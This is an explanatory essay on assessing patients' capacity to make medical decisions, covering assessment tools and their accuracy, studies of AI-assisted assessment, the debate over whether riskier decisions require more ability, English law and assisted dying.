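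The Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE) is also an interview about the decision at hand. The assessor checks whether the patient understands her medical problem, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, her right to refuse, and the likely consequences of accepting or refusing. He also considers whether depression or psychosis is driving her choice. The interview takes less than half an hour, and doctors can download the ACE free with training material. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums and Zembrzuska, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of capacity instruments and judged the ACE the best available for doctors.

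Likelihood ratios measure how accurate a capacity test is. The positive ratio is the share of incapable patients who fail the test divided by the share of capable patients who fail it. The negative ratio makes the same comparison for patients who pass. The Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE) has a positive ratio of 8.5 and a negative ratio of 0.21. A doctor multiplies the odds of incapacity before the test by the ratio that matches the patient's result to get the odds after it.

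About 26% of medical inpatients lack capacity. If a doctor knows nothing else about an inpatient, failing the ACE raises the probability that she lacks capacity from 26% to about 75%, while passing lowers it to about 7%. Only 2.8% of healthy elderly people lack capacity, so for them a failure raises the probability to just 20%. Four out of five failures in this group would be false alarms, which is a good practical argument for presuming capacity and testing only where there is real doubt.

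These calculations are less exact than they look. The confidence interval for the ACE's positive likelihood ratio runs from 3.9 to 19, so the inpatient's 75% could be anything from 58% to 87%. The Hopkins Competency Assessment Test has a higher ratio, 54, but its interval runs from 3.5 to 846. It also measures a general ability to give consent, so it is weak evidence of whether a patient can make a particular decision.

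### Why the Mini-Mental State Examination is not a capacity test

Clinicians often test capacity with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of cognition. The patient gives the date, remembers three words, does simple arithmetic or spelling, and copies a drawing. None of these tasks concerns her treatment, so her score is the same whether she is deciding about a flu vaccination or an amputation.

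Sessums and Zembrzuska found that an MMSE score below 20 raised the odds of incapacity about sixfold, and that a score above 24 cut them to about a seventh. Scores from 20 to 24 did not change the odds, yet doctors are most likely to want help with patients in this range. *Performing capacity evaluations*, an article for clinicians, however, describes the MMSE as not predictive of capacity at all, though it correlates with clinicians' judgments of incapacity.

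A good score can also mislead. Miss Northern might have done well on the MMSE, because none of its questions would have revealed her belief that her gangrenous feet were merely dirty.

### Twenty-three instruments and two kinds of appreciation

*Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025), the most recent systematic review, covers 23 instruments for assessing consent to treatment. Most are based on the four abilities, but their questions differ quite a lot. For example, only some check whether the patient knows that she may refuse.

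Instruments differ most in how they test appreciation, and these differences could change a verdict. Some, including the MacCAT-T, test whether the patient acknowledges her illness and the possible treatments, while others test whether she can foresee the consequences of her decision. Several test both, and a few add questions about distrust of the staff.

The 88-year-old woman might acknowledge that she had fallen, was weak and could have rehabilitation, yet be unable to picture what would happen at home. She would then do well on the first kind of question and badly on the second. Starson, the Canadian patient who refused to call his condition an illness, might have done badly on the first and well on the second. A doctor who reports that a patient "lacks appreciation" should therefore say which questions he asked.

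Kupsch and colleagues found that all of these instruments would have limitations or need adjustments if used for people requesting assisted suicide, largely because the designers had assumed that the person was ill and choosing among treatments. Only six covered all four abilities and applied to the decision at hand. Among the five they could examine, only one, a Swiss form called the U-Doc, includes a reminder for the assessor to consider his own values and conflicts of interest.

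The review also notes that researchers have no independent way to establish who has capacity, so they usually validate an instrument by comparing it with expert opinion or an established test. That test has sometimes been the MMSE, which Kupsch and colleagues consider unsuitable for assessing capacity. Calling the ACE accurate therefore means that its results match experts' conclusions.

### Who fails

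The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study is still the most careful attempt to compare patients with people who are not ill. Grisso and Appelbaum recruited 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with angina or related heart disease. They matched each patient with someone from the community who was similar in age, sex, race, education and occupation. Research assistants gave everyone a standard description of an illness and its treatments, and scored their understanding and reasoning. The patients also answered questions about appreciation, which did not apply to people without an illness.

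| Group | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired appreciation | Adequate on everything tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28% | 24% | 23% | 48% |
| Major depression | 5% | 8% | 12% | 76% |
| Heart disease | 7% | 0% | 2% | 88% |
| Community | 2% | 2% | not tested | 96% |

About half the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on every measure, only days after entering hospital. These figures contradict any rule that all psychiatric inpatients are unable to make decisions. The patients who did badly on understanding and reasoning tended to have more severe symptoms, especially disordered thinking.

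Patients with schizophrenia most often rejected treatment because they thought it was meant to harm them, while those with depression thought they were too sick for anything to help. Indecision was not a sign of illness. In the vignette, 12% of the people matched with the schizophrenia group could not say which treatment they would recommend, compared with 3% of the patients.

The true rates of impairment among patients were probably higher than the study found, because treating clinicians kept researchers away from some of the most disturbed patients. The rate in the community was low partly because Grisso and Appelbaum set the cutoffs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5% of any community group would fall below them. The study shows how patients compare with ordinary adults, but it cannot show how much ability a decision about treatment requires.

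The choice of which abilities to test matters as much as the cutoff. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which covers the same groups, reports that similar proportions of patients did badly on each measure, but different patients did badly on different measures. In the schizophrenia group, 28% would have been at risk of losing their authority under a state law that mentioned only understanding, compared with 52% under a law that required understanding, reasoning and appreciation.

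A second example comes from research on consent to take part in studies. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* found that 84% of 37 patients were incapable on at least one ability when the researchers derived the cutoffs from normal scores, compared with 62% when experts chose the cutoffs. The change in cutoffs altered the result for eight patients, even though their answers were the same.

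The usual source for rates of incapacity among medical patients is the review by Sessums and Zembrzuska, which excluded people with severe mental illness. The highest rate was 68%, among people with learning disabilities, followed by 54% among people with Alzheimer's disease and 44% among nursing home residents. The rate was 26% among medical inpatients and 20% among people with mild cognitive impairment. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) cite a similar estimate for adult inpatients, that a quarter to a third lack capacity at the time of important decisions, and an estimate of about 40% to 45% for psychiatric inpatients.

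A doctor cannot judge an individual's capacity from these rates. Even in the group with learning disabilities, nearly a third had capacity.

### How often clinicians miss incapacity, and how often they agree

Sessums and Zembrzuska report that clinicians who didn't use a formal instrument recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity, though they were usually right when they did suspect incapacity. On a ward of 100 medical patients, 26 might lack capacity. Doctors would identify about 11 of those patients, miss 15, and wrongly suspect incapacity in about four of the other 74.

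Barstow and colleagues say it is unclear whether doctors fail to notice incapacity or are reluctant to diagnose it. Results from one nursing home study, *Clinicians' judgement of capacity of nursing home patients to give informed consent*, suggest that both happen. Of 44 patients, 20 failed the Hopkins test, and the staff had identified 13 of them as incapable. But the staff had not used the procedures in state law to arrange a surrogate for any of the patients they considered incapable.

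Agreement between assessors is different from accuracy, because doctors can all fail to notice that the same patient lacks capacity. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), the neuropsychologist Daniel Marson and colleagues had five experienced physicians watch videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. For the patients, kappa was 0.14, which was not significantly better than chance.

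The physicians had watched the same tapes, so they disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they saw the patients on different days or asked different questions. In a follow-up, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson, 2000), physicians judged patients with Alzheimer's disease under specific legal standards, and kappa rose to 0.48. The two figures come from separate studies, so the explicit standards may not account for the whole improvement, but one would expect an improvement if vague criteria caused much of the disagreement.

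A kappa of 0.48 is still only moderate agreement, but people with mild Alzheimer's disease are hard to assess because many of them are close to the threshold for capacity. Assessors would agree much more often about a random sample of adults, most of whom plainly have capacity.

Structured instruments appear more reliable. When two people score the same MacCAT-T or ACE interview, their inter-rater reliability is usually 0.80 or higher. But this measures agreement on scores, and deciding from those scores whether a person has capacity still requires judgement. Newer research is examining who should make that decision. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of advance care planning in dementia, includes a plan to compare dementia care managers' capacity judgements with those that physicians and psychotherapists make from recordings of the same conversations.

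This is a concern because one treating doctor's opinion normally decides whether a patient has capacity. The choice of assessor hardly matters in clear cases, but it may determine whether a patient near the threshold keeps her authority, and she usually has no say in it. A second assessor is an easy precaution to take before overriding such a patient.

### Do people who pass understand what they agree to?

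Patients often understand much less than their doctors suppose. The best illustration in the MacArthur study comes from the healthy volunteers. Each heard five paragraphs about an illness, a treatment, its benefits and risks, and an alternative, and then had to explain the information in their own words. Within minutes of hearing the material, the three community groups averaged between 6.1 and 6.7 out of 10, yet 96% of the volunteers counted as adequate.

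Having a personal stake in the information didn't seem to help. The heart patients, who heard about their own disease, scored 6.7, almost exactly the same as the people matched with them.

Scores did improve when the researchers went through the material again one paragraph at a time and tested people after each. The community averages rose to between 8.1 and 8.7. The average for patients with schizophrenia rose from 4.7 to 6.2, about what their healthy counterparts had scored after hearing the material once. Grisso and Appelbaum acknowledge that some severely disturbed patients are unlikely to benefit from any amount of explanation. But a doctor who explained the material only once before testing would have mistaken many poor performances for poor ability.

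The law on capacity is concerned with a patient's ability to understand because, if she needed actual understanding to keep her authority, a surgeon could take it away by explaining things unclearly. Most healthy adults would also lose their authority at some point, since few absorb everything at once.

An assessor can observe only performance and has to infer ability from it. A patient who explains her operation correctly has shown that she can understand it. A poor explanation is weaker evidence of inability, because the patient may be tired, frightened or poorly informed. MacIntyre and colleagues report that physicians commonly overestimate how much medical information their patients can follow, particularly when the patients are Black, and that failures of communication are among the most common reasons for findings of incapacity. If so, some of these findings reflect the doctor's poor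 communication rather than the patient's inability to decide.

Forgetting is even weaker evidence of incapacity. A patient who cannot list the risks of her operation a week after consenting may have weighed them properly at the time. Under the Mental Capacity Act, someone who can retain the relevant information for only a short time may still be able to decide.

### Could an AI system assess capacity?

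Unaided clinicians assess capacity badly, and MacIntyre and colleagues suggest several ways AI could help. It could read medical records and sort patients by their risk of lacking capacity. It could warn a psychiatrist that requests like the one he has received have often reflected bias or rarely changed a patient's care. It could also help an assessor choose questions by suggesting whether a patient's difficulty lies in her memory or in what people have told her. They do not expect AI to replace human assessors soon.

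No published trial seems to have used language models to score real capacity interviews. The closest is a Turkish study of guardianship, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026). It covered 234 people whom courts had referred to a hospital board of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a forensic physician. The researchers gave three language models released in late 2025 (ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) a written summary of each case and the relevant law, and asked each model to recommend one of four protective measures or none.

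The models agreed with the boards fairly well, with kappas from 0.60 to 0.73. The most accurate model matched the board in 86% of cases, compared with 66% for recommending full guardianship for everyone. When the researchers repeated the exercise a month later, the models gave the same answer at least 94% of the time.

But the models had an easier task than the boards. The summaries already contained the specialists' findings, and the researchers' published sample includes a psychiatrist's report of "impaired insight and judgment". Reaching a recommendation from that finding is much simpler than interviewing an old man to work out whether his judgment is impaired. Guardianship also involves more than the capacity to make one medical decision.

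The models also made worrying errors with people who ask for a guardian because of old age, disability or serious illness. Turkish law has a separate measure for these cases, but the models identified only about 30% of them and usually recommended full guardianship on grounds of mental disorder instead. Aydogan and colleagues point out that the errors were partly due to missing information, because the summaries did not mention whether the person had asked for help, which is legally decisive. They also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnosis and disability and too little to remaining ability, a mistake human assessors have made for decades.

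Two other studies are more similar to the interview itself, although neither concerns capacity. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, and 108 early-career clinicians rated the recordings. The best models agreed with an expert panel on 72% of items, more than most of the clinicians did. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there, while the models more often declined to rate an item.

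The second is less encouraging. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, built 880 automated raters from 11 open models with varying prompts and scoring methods, and applied them to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%. Even among raters with reasonable overall accuracy, two picked at random disagreed on average 40% of the time about whether to flag a person. Two hospitals using different systems might therefore get different answers, even if each hospital's answers were consistent. Marson found the same problem among physicians, but it would be harder to notice here because everyone in a given hospital would be using the same rater.

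MacIntyre and colleagues raise further objections. A model trained on past assessments may reproduce their racial bias, and nobody can readily inspect how it reached an answer. Some patients will not want software involved in assessing their capacity, and there is no established procedure for asking them. An assessment is also a conversation that can help a patient understand her choice, and she would lose that help if a program assessed her from her records instead. And if a finding of incapacity is wrong, somebody should be held accountable.

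A doctor can always overrule the system, but MacIntyre and colleagues argue that this would make things worse if the system were consistently more accurate than doctors. That would be a serious objection if anyone could show such accuracy. In breast cancer, a biopsy can show whether the radiologist or the software was right, but a capacity judgment can only be checked against the opinions of other assessors. When a system disagrees with them, it may be correcting their errors or making new ones, and a high agreement score does not show which.

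Screening avoids some of these difficulties. A system that talked with patients before they signed a consent form might identify confused patients who were about to agree, whom doctors now rarely assess. It would have to be trained on more than existing hospital records, since those mostly describe assessments of people who refused. It would also produce false alarms, so a flagged patient should get a second explanation and, if doubt remained, an interview with a doctor. The patient would keep her authority unless that doctor found that she lacked capacity.

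## Should riskier decisions require more ability?

Grisso and Appelbaum gave the MacCAT-T no pass mark partly because they think the ability a patient needs depends on the probable consequences of her choice. Suppose a woman with mild dementia has pneumonia. She can follow a short explanation but loses some of the details. Few doctors would question her capacity to choose between two equally good antibiotics, but if she refused both and would probably die as a result, most would want to know much more about her thinking before accepting her refusal.

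This caution has two main defences. According to the sliding-scale view, refusing the antibiotics takes more ability than choosing between them, so she may have the capacity to choose but not to refuse. According to the evidential view, both decisions take the same ability, but her doctors need stronger proof that she has it before they let her die.

### Where the sliding scale came from

Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, in *Risk and Capacity*, trace the sliding scale to American bioethics. In 1982 a presidential commission suggested that doctors could require less ability, and assess it less carefully, when little depended on the decision. Two years later the bioethicist James Drane proposed three tiers, writing "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard." Mellgard and Gligorov explain in *Complexity, not Severity* that Drane thought a patient needed only to be aware of her situation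 to decide about a low-risk treatment that would keep her alive, but had to understand and appreciate what her choice would mean if it was potentially harmful and went against standard practice.

Buchanan and Brock, who had both worked on the commission's report, gave the most influential defence in *Deciding for Others* (1986), which they later turned into a book. They argued that the standard should vary with the expected harm or benefit of the patient's choice, because an assessment of capacity has to balance her self-determination against her welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, hospitals would honour any choice a patient managed to express if they cared only about self-determination. They don't honour every such choice, so the threshold must already be a compromise with her welfare, and it seems natural to strike a different compromise when she has more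 to lose.

English judges reached the same conclusion in the 1990s. In *Re T* (1992), a case about a woman who had refused a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Five years later, in *Re MB*, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss said much the same.

### The two views in symbols

Some algebra makes the difference between the views clearer. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure a death and a violation of self-determination on one scale. Let W be the wrong of overriding a patient who has capacity, and H the harm a bad choice would do her.

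On the evidential view, what matters is p, the probability that she has capacity. Her doctors might honour the choice of a patient who lacks capacity, which has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. Or they might override a patient who has it, which has an expected cost of p × W. They should honour her choice if doing so has the lower expected cost:

(1 − p) × H < p × W, which rearranges to p > H / (H + W)

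If W is 4 and H is 1, her doctors should honour her choice as long as p is above 0.2. If H is 16 instead, p has to be above 0.8. She needs the same ability in both cases, but her doctors must be surer that she has it when H is higher.

For the sliding scale, suppose her doctors know exactly how able she is. Let q be the chance that she chooses against her own aims. Honouring her choice has an expected cost of q × H, and overriding it costs W. They should honour it only if:

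q × H < W, which rearranges to q < W / H

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits this formula. A cookery student makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, whether a failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school. Likewise, a patient with q = 0.1 is equally good at deciding whether H is 16 or 80. If W is 4, she passes when H is 16, because the limit is 0.25, but fails when H is 80, because the limit is 0.05.

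| Harm of a bad choice (with W = 4) | Evidential view: p must be above | Sliding scale: q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 0.2 | no limit |
| H = 16 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| H = 80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The top row shows a problem with the sliding scale. When a bad choice would do less harm than overriding the patient, she counts as capable even if she is certain to choose against her own aims. The philosopher Mark Wicclair, one of the scale's main critics, warned that doctors would classify patients as capable for agreeing with them, whatever the patients' mental state. It would be more accurate to say that the patient lacks capacity but that her decision is not worth overriding.

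The formula also assumes that whoever decides instead never makes a mistake. If the patient's daughter would choose against her mother's aims with probability r, giving her the decision prevents only (q − r) × H of expected harm. With q at 0.1, r at 0.08 and H at 80, that is 1.6, which is less than W. The mother should then keep her authority, although under the simple version of the scale she would lose it.

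The evidential formula also leaves out the harm of overriding people who lack capacity, which Den Hartogh (2015) points out in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* A woman with dementia whose carers won't let her cook her own meals or spend her own money will feel that nobody treats her as an equal, and explaining the reasons to her may not help. If the harm of overriding such a patient is 2, the proof required at H = 16 falls from 0.8 to 0.78. At H = 1, her doctors should let her have her way however unlikely it is that she has capacity.

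The two views differ in practice when further assessment can change p, though some writers doubt that there is any practical difference. Another interview, or an interpreter, may satisfy a doctor who holds the evidential view. Under the sliding scale, however, a patient whose q is known to be 0.1 will fail the test for a sufficiently risky decision no matter how often the doctor interviews her.

But more interviews cannot always settle the matter. Douglas notes in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (2022) that doctors can be unsure both how able a patient is and how much ability a decision requires. Getting to know her reduces only the first doubt. If her doctors know her abilities perfectly but cannot tell whether those abilities are sufficient, p may stay at 0.6 forever. The evidential view would then let her make minor decisions but not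 grave ones, just as the sliding scale would.

### Able to say yes but not no

Refusing antibiotics could kill the woman with pneumonia, while accepting them risks little worse than an upset stomach. Under the sliding scale, she may therefore have the capacity to accept them but not to refuse them. Wicclair finds this odd, because either answer requires her to compare what would happen with the drugs and without them.

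Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, make the same objection and illustrate it with a severely depressed man who has stopped eating and drinking because he wants to die. Drugs have not helped him. He understands that electroconvulsive therapy would probably work and that he will die without food or fluids, but he refuses both the therapy and a drip. Culver and Gert then imagine that he feels slightly less hopeless and agrees to both. His doctors would go ahead without questioning his competence. If he changed his mind just before they inserted the drip, they would override him, even though he had learned nothing new and his intellectual abilities had not changed at any point.

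Culver and Gert ask what this man could do to demonstrate his competence while still refusing. If the answer is nothing, his doctors are objecting to his decision and not to his ability to make it. (Whether a very harmful choice can itself be evidence of incapacity is a separate question.)

Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry between consent and refusal as a consequence of their view. Other writers try to explain it by treating the two as separate decisions. Mellgard and Gligorov do not think risk should move the threshold, but they suggest that a patient who refuses dialysis has to understand how she would die, while one who accepts it has to understand what life on dialysis is like. This is unconvincing, because a patient can't understand either choice without knowing both that she would die without dialysis and what life on it would be like.

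They also suggest that someone who has always wanted to stay alive would have to revise her values to refuse, which might be especially hard for a person with dementia. That may be true, but if she cannot consider refusing, her agreement is not much of a choice either.

Den Hartogh offers supporters of the sliding scale a better reply. Having authority over a choice means that one's answer counts, whichever answer it is, so a patient who lacks the ability to refuse a treatment with authority also lacks the ability to accept it with authority. He therefore allows risk to raise the threshold, but only for the choice as a whole. Because one of the options open to the woman with pneumonia could be fatal, she must meet the same higher standard whether she is inclined to accept treatment or refuse it.

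His version removes the contradiction, but it means that if she refuses the antibiotics, fails the assessment and then changes her mind, her doctors still need a surrogate's consent. Most doctors would probably be relieved and start the drip. Den Hartogh thinks the ordinary presumption of capacity hides this problem, because nobody assesses the capacity of a patient who agrees to treatment.

The evidential view does not fully avoid the asymmetry. Suppose p is 0.6 for the woman with pneumonia, and H is 1 if she accepts the antibiotics and 16 if she refuses. Her doctors need p to be above 0.2 to act on her consent and above 0.8 to act on her refusal, so they would accept her consent but override her refusal on the same evidence.

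Douglas defends this result. Doctors usually offer only treatments that they believe will benefit the patient, and their judgment is fairly reliable. If they mistakenly judge that a consenting patient has capacity, she still gets a treatment that is probably good for her, whereas the same mistake about a refusing patient deprives her of it. The asymmetry is only in the harm that errors cause, so Douglas can say that the true standard is the same for consent and refusal.

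That makes sense as a rule for deciding whom to investigate, but it is a weaker reason to rely on the consent of someone who probably lacks capacity. At p = 0.3, she probably lacks capacity, yet under the formula her doctors should still act on her consent. The treatment may well be right for her, and if so a surrogate can agree to it. The doctors should ask one, because the argument assumes that they recommended the right treatment, and a patient who cannot follow their explanation will not notice if they didn't.

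### Who decides how much harm there is?

The sliding-scale formula also lets an assessor take authority away from almost anyone by rating the outcome as bad enough. A patient who chooses against her own aims only once in a hundred decisions has a q of 0.01. If W is 4 and the assessor rates her death at 500, the limit for q is 0.008, and she fails.

In 1991, the legal scholar Elyn Saks objected that the sliding scale requires more competence for "bad" decisions. "The critical problem is, who is to define harm?" she wrote. A Jehovah's Witness and her surgeon may agree about every medical fact but disagree about whether death is worse than a transfusion. If the surgeon's view sets the standard, the patient needs unusual ability to act on her own religion. Saks later allowed that risk could matter for extremely consequential decisions, but she still objected to letting the evaluator judge which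 decisions are good.

A related worry is that the sliding scale makes an important principle empty. Most defenders of patients' rights hold that doctors should never override a patient for her own good if she has capacity. But if doctors count the harm her choice could cause her when they decide whether she has capacity, any patient they would want to override for her own good lacks capacity by definition. Den Hartogh, who agrees that harm should count, accepts that the sliding scale conceals paternalism in this way. Brock has replied that the principle would be empty only if the wish to protect a patient were enough to find her incompetent, whereas the scale still requires some defect in her understanding or reasoning.

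Brock's reply is right about clear cases, because a patient with flawless understanding and reasoning has a q close to zero and will pass almost any test. But nearly everyone's understanding has some defect. The MacArthur volunteers, for example, forgot a third of what they had just heard. An assessor who wants to find a defect will therefore find one when the stakes are high enough.

Supporters of the scale could measure harm by the patient's own values instead. Then the Jehovah's Witness might lose little by dying and a great deal by accepting blood, so accepting it would take more ability than refusing it. This is fairer, but the assessor would have to know what she really values before knowing whether she can decide. An assessor who is confident about her values has already answered most of that question, while one who isn't still faces the uncertainty that the evidential view is meant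 to handle.

*Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends a threshold that rises with risk on different grounds. It argues that finding someone competent gives her complete protection against interference, and that this protection should cover everyone who intuitively seems entitled to make her own healthcare decisions. The argument appeals to people who want capacity and authority always to go together. It does not help with Saks's problem, because someone still has to judge how risky the decision is.

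### Is it risk or complexity?

Defenders of the sliding scale sometimes compare a patient with an acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope above a safety net but not without one. According to Douglas, Rob Lawlor builds on work by Ian Wilks and uses this example to suggest that competence can depend on risk. Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker reply that the net makes the acrobat safer but no more competent. They also ask why a riskier choice should require more ability, since a decision can be hard but safe, or easy but dangerous. *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (2022) repeats their claim that risk should make no difference to the standard.

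Mellgard and Gligorov want to keep a sliding scale but base it on complexity. The risks of refusing an appendectomy are easy to grasp because they are so severe. Choosing between two chemotherapies with similar side effects and uncertain, limited benefits is much harder, even though refusing both might not have severe consequences.

They add that a decision can be complex for one patient and simple for another. People with early Alzheimer's disease usually struggle to form new memories but keep older knowledge for longer. A woman who has managed her diabetes for thirty years may still be able to decide about insulin, but not about a lung disease diagnosed last week. She may also be able to appoint a surrogate, because she can rely on what she has long known about her family, even though a bad choice could do her lasting harm.

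This is a useful correction to the habit of treating grave decisions as difficult ones. It also explains some of the sliding scale's intuitive appeal, since a patient has more to understand when an operation has many possible complications. But the threshold does not have to move with complexity, because a rule that patients must understand the relevant information already requires them to understand more when there is more of it.

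Complexity also cannot explain why doctors worry about the woman with pneumonia. She has to understand that she will probably die if she doesn't take the tablets, which is about as simple as medical information gets. Doctors worry because a mistake would be fatal, and any account of their caution has to explain why that matters. The evidential view does so without claiming that the decision is hard.

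### Where would a fixed threshold be?

A [systematic review] of the debate suggests that much of the disagreement is about what the word "capacity" means.

The review covered 41 publications up to early 2022. Of these, 22 supported the sliding scale, 12 supported only the evidential view, and seven supported neither. No publication that criticised the sliding scale also attacked the evidential view. The counts can't be read as a poll, because several authors appear more than once and the 22 include works that endorsed both views. But positions on risk closely followed positions on how to determine a patient's authority. All 12 publications that determined it in one step, by considering her abilities and the risk together, supported the sliding scale. None of the seven that first assessed her abilities and then considered separately whether to respect her decision supported it.

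Culver and Gert are in the second camp. They would say openly that the depressed man has capacity and that his doctors may override him anyway, because his refusal will kill him and benefit nobody. They note that in 1990 almost every American state allowed doctors to detain people who were mentally ill and dangerous without asking whether they were competent to decide about admission. Den Hartogh thinks this position differs from the sliding scale only in wording, since both use the same facts to reach the same result. But the wording matters to the patient. Doctors who tell him he cannot decide have dismissed his arguments in advance, while if they say "you understand this perfectly well, and we are stopping you because you will die", he can still argue about whether they should.

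Den Hartogh's main challenge to people who want a fixed threshold based on ability alone is to say where it is and why. If all that matters is that people control their own lives, a patient should need only enough ability to tell her options apart and pick one. Almost any conscious adult can do that, including Miss Northern. Anyone who asks for more must be worried about what will happen to the patient, and so is already taking her welfare into account. Since some decisions threaten her welfare far more than others, den Hartogh sees no reason to keep the threshold fixed.

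The law lets ordinary adults take serious risks without having to pass a test first. They can climb mountains, marry someone they met two weeks ago or put their savings into a restaurant. It would be unfair to ask more of a patient than of other adults just because she is in hospital. This explains why the threshold should not rise above what ordinary adults can manage, but not why it shouldn't be lower. On that question, den Hartogh seems right that concern for people's welfare helped to set the threshold.

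But welfare can influence where a threshold is without moving it for each person. Governments set the standard for a driving test with accidents in mind, and they do not fail a driver who has passed because she plans to drive on a mountain road. A fixed standard will sometimes give a worse result than a perfect judge would reach by weighing everything afresh. Assessors of capacity are far from perfect judges, and they usually have an opinion about what the patient should do. Den Hartogh himself calls human fallibility the strongest argument for basing authority on ability alone, at least in law. (He would nevertheless stop using capacity as a yes-or-no concept, and Fogal and Schwan would abandon it altogether.)

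The fixed threshold is a convention rather than a natural boundary in the mind, but there are good reasons for it. Those reasons are enough to prefer the evidential view to the sliding scale in most cases. A doctor who overrides a clearly capable patient to save her life therefore needs to defend doing so, and should not be able to avoid the argument by finding that she lacks capacity.

### What clinicians and English courts do

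In practice, clinicians seem to take risk into account when they judge capacity. Mellgard and Gligorov cite a 2006 experiment in which Scott Kim and colleagues used videos to study capacity judgments and found that they varied with how risky the assessors thought the decision was. These judgments alone don't show whether the assessors wanted patients to have more ability or wanted more proof that they had enough.

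In a study of people with Alzheimer's disease, assessors found fewer of them able to consent to a trial involving sham surgery than to appoint someone to decide for them. Mellgard and Gligorov point out that the patients may have found the appointment easier, or the assessors may have required less ability for it because that decision seemed less dangerous.

Lord Donaldson's remark in *Re T* may no longer be the law in England and Wales. Shipsides and colleagues argue that the Mental Capacity Act adopts neither the sliding scale nor the evidential view. The Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, at first seemed to agree with Lord Donaldson, but later in 1993 it said that it had "some difficulty" with the idea of a greater capacity. In its view, a patient might need to understand more information for some decisions, but a broad understanding of it would always be enough.

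The Commission favoured the evidential view. It thought the ordinary civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, already became stricter as the consequences became graver. The Mental Capacity Act adopted the balance of probabilities, but in 2008 the House of Lords rejected the stricter version in *Re B*, a case about taking a child into care. Lady Hale called the standard "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", and said the seriousness of the consequences made no difference to it. Lord Hoffmann said there was only one civil standard. The Court of Protection, which decides cases under the Act, has followed that decision.

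English courts act as if H and W were always equal, so the line stays at 0.5. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the woman with pneumonia has capacity to refuse her antibiotics. On the evidential view, with H at 16 and W at 4, he should override her, but the Act requires him to let her refuse.

Risk still matters indirectly, because the information a person must understand includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. Shipsides and colleagues compare two men recovering from head injuries who want to make the same kind of speculative investment. One is risking a tiny part of his savings and the other nearly everything. The second man has to understand what losing the money would do to his ability to pay for his future care, so he may lack capacity even if his abilities are identical to the first man's. The standard is the same for both men, but the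 second man's decision is more complex. This approach also avoids the asymmetry, because a patient has to understand the consequences of both consent and refusal, whichever she prefers.

Risk can also determine how thoroughly staff assess capacity. *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013) concerned a man who repeatedly refused life-saving treatment while showing symptoms of a mental disorder. His doctors took his refusals at face value, and he died. The European Court of Human Rights held that this breached his right to life, because the doctors should have established whether he had the capacity to decide before relying on his refusals. Shipsides and colleagues conclude that the higher the risk, the more time and expertise staff should devote to the assessment.

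This is the most attractive part of their account. A thorough assessment protects the patient from being wrongly judged capable or incapable, since it may show that she understands far more than a hurried doctor supposed, and it can be justified without raising the standard for capacity. But the evidential view returns in clinical practice. Outside court, a doctor needs only a reasonable belief that a patient lacks capacity, and Shipsides and colleagues accept that weak grounds are enough to make that belief reasonable in an emergency, when her life is at stake and there is little time to investigate. That seems defensible for an hour or a night, but the emergency doesn't excuse a poor assessment once there is time for a proper one.

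### Assisted dying

A request for help to die is the hardest test of these views, because the outcome is certain and irreversible. A growing number of countries have legalised assisted suicide, in which someone provides the means and the person takes the final step herself. Capacity is an important requirement, and Kupsch and colleagues report that many writers call for a formal assessment even when nobody has reason to doubt the person's capacity.

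The sliding scale works badly for requests for assisted dying. If death counts as a harm of 400 and W is still 4, q has to be below 0.01. Few healthy people are that reliable about the largest decisions of their lives, so a country could legalise assisted dying and hardly anyone would have the capacity to request it.

Death is plausibly a much smaller harm to someone with a few painful weeks left than to someone who might live another fifty years. But the scale would then require less ability of a dying patient than of a healthy one. A muddled man with advanced cancer could pass the capacity test for assisted dying, while a physically healthy woman with excellent judgement failed it. A legislature may have good reasons to restrict assisted dying to terminally ill people, but it should put that restriction in the eligibility rules, where the public can see and debate it, rather than leave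 doctors to tell healthy applicants that they are unable to decide.

The evidential view fits better. With H at 400 and W at 4, p has to be above 0.99, which may be achievable for someone whose abilities are plainly well above any reasonable threshold. Two assessors could interview her separately, and again some weeks later. A person near the threshold could not meet this standard, because even a perfect assessment would leave doubt about whether her abilities were sufficient. She might lose the option of assisted dying while keeping authority over most of her treatment. That is a real loss to her, but assessors can sometimes correct a mistaken refusal by waiting and assessing her again, which they cannot do after a mistaken death.

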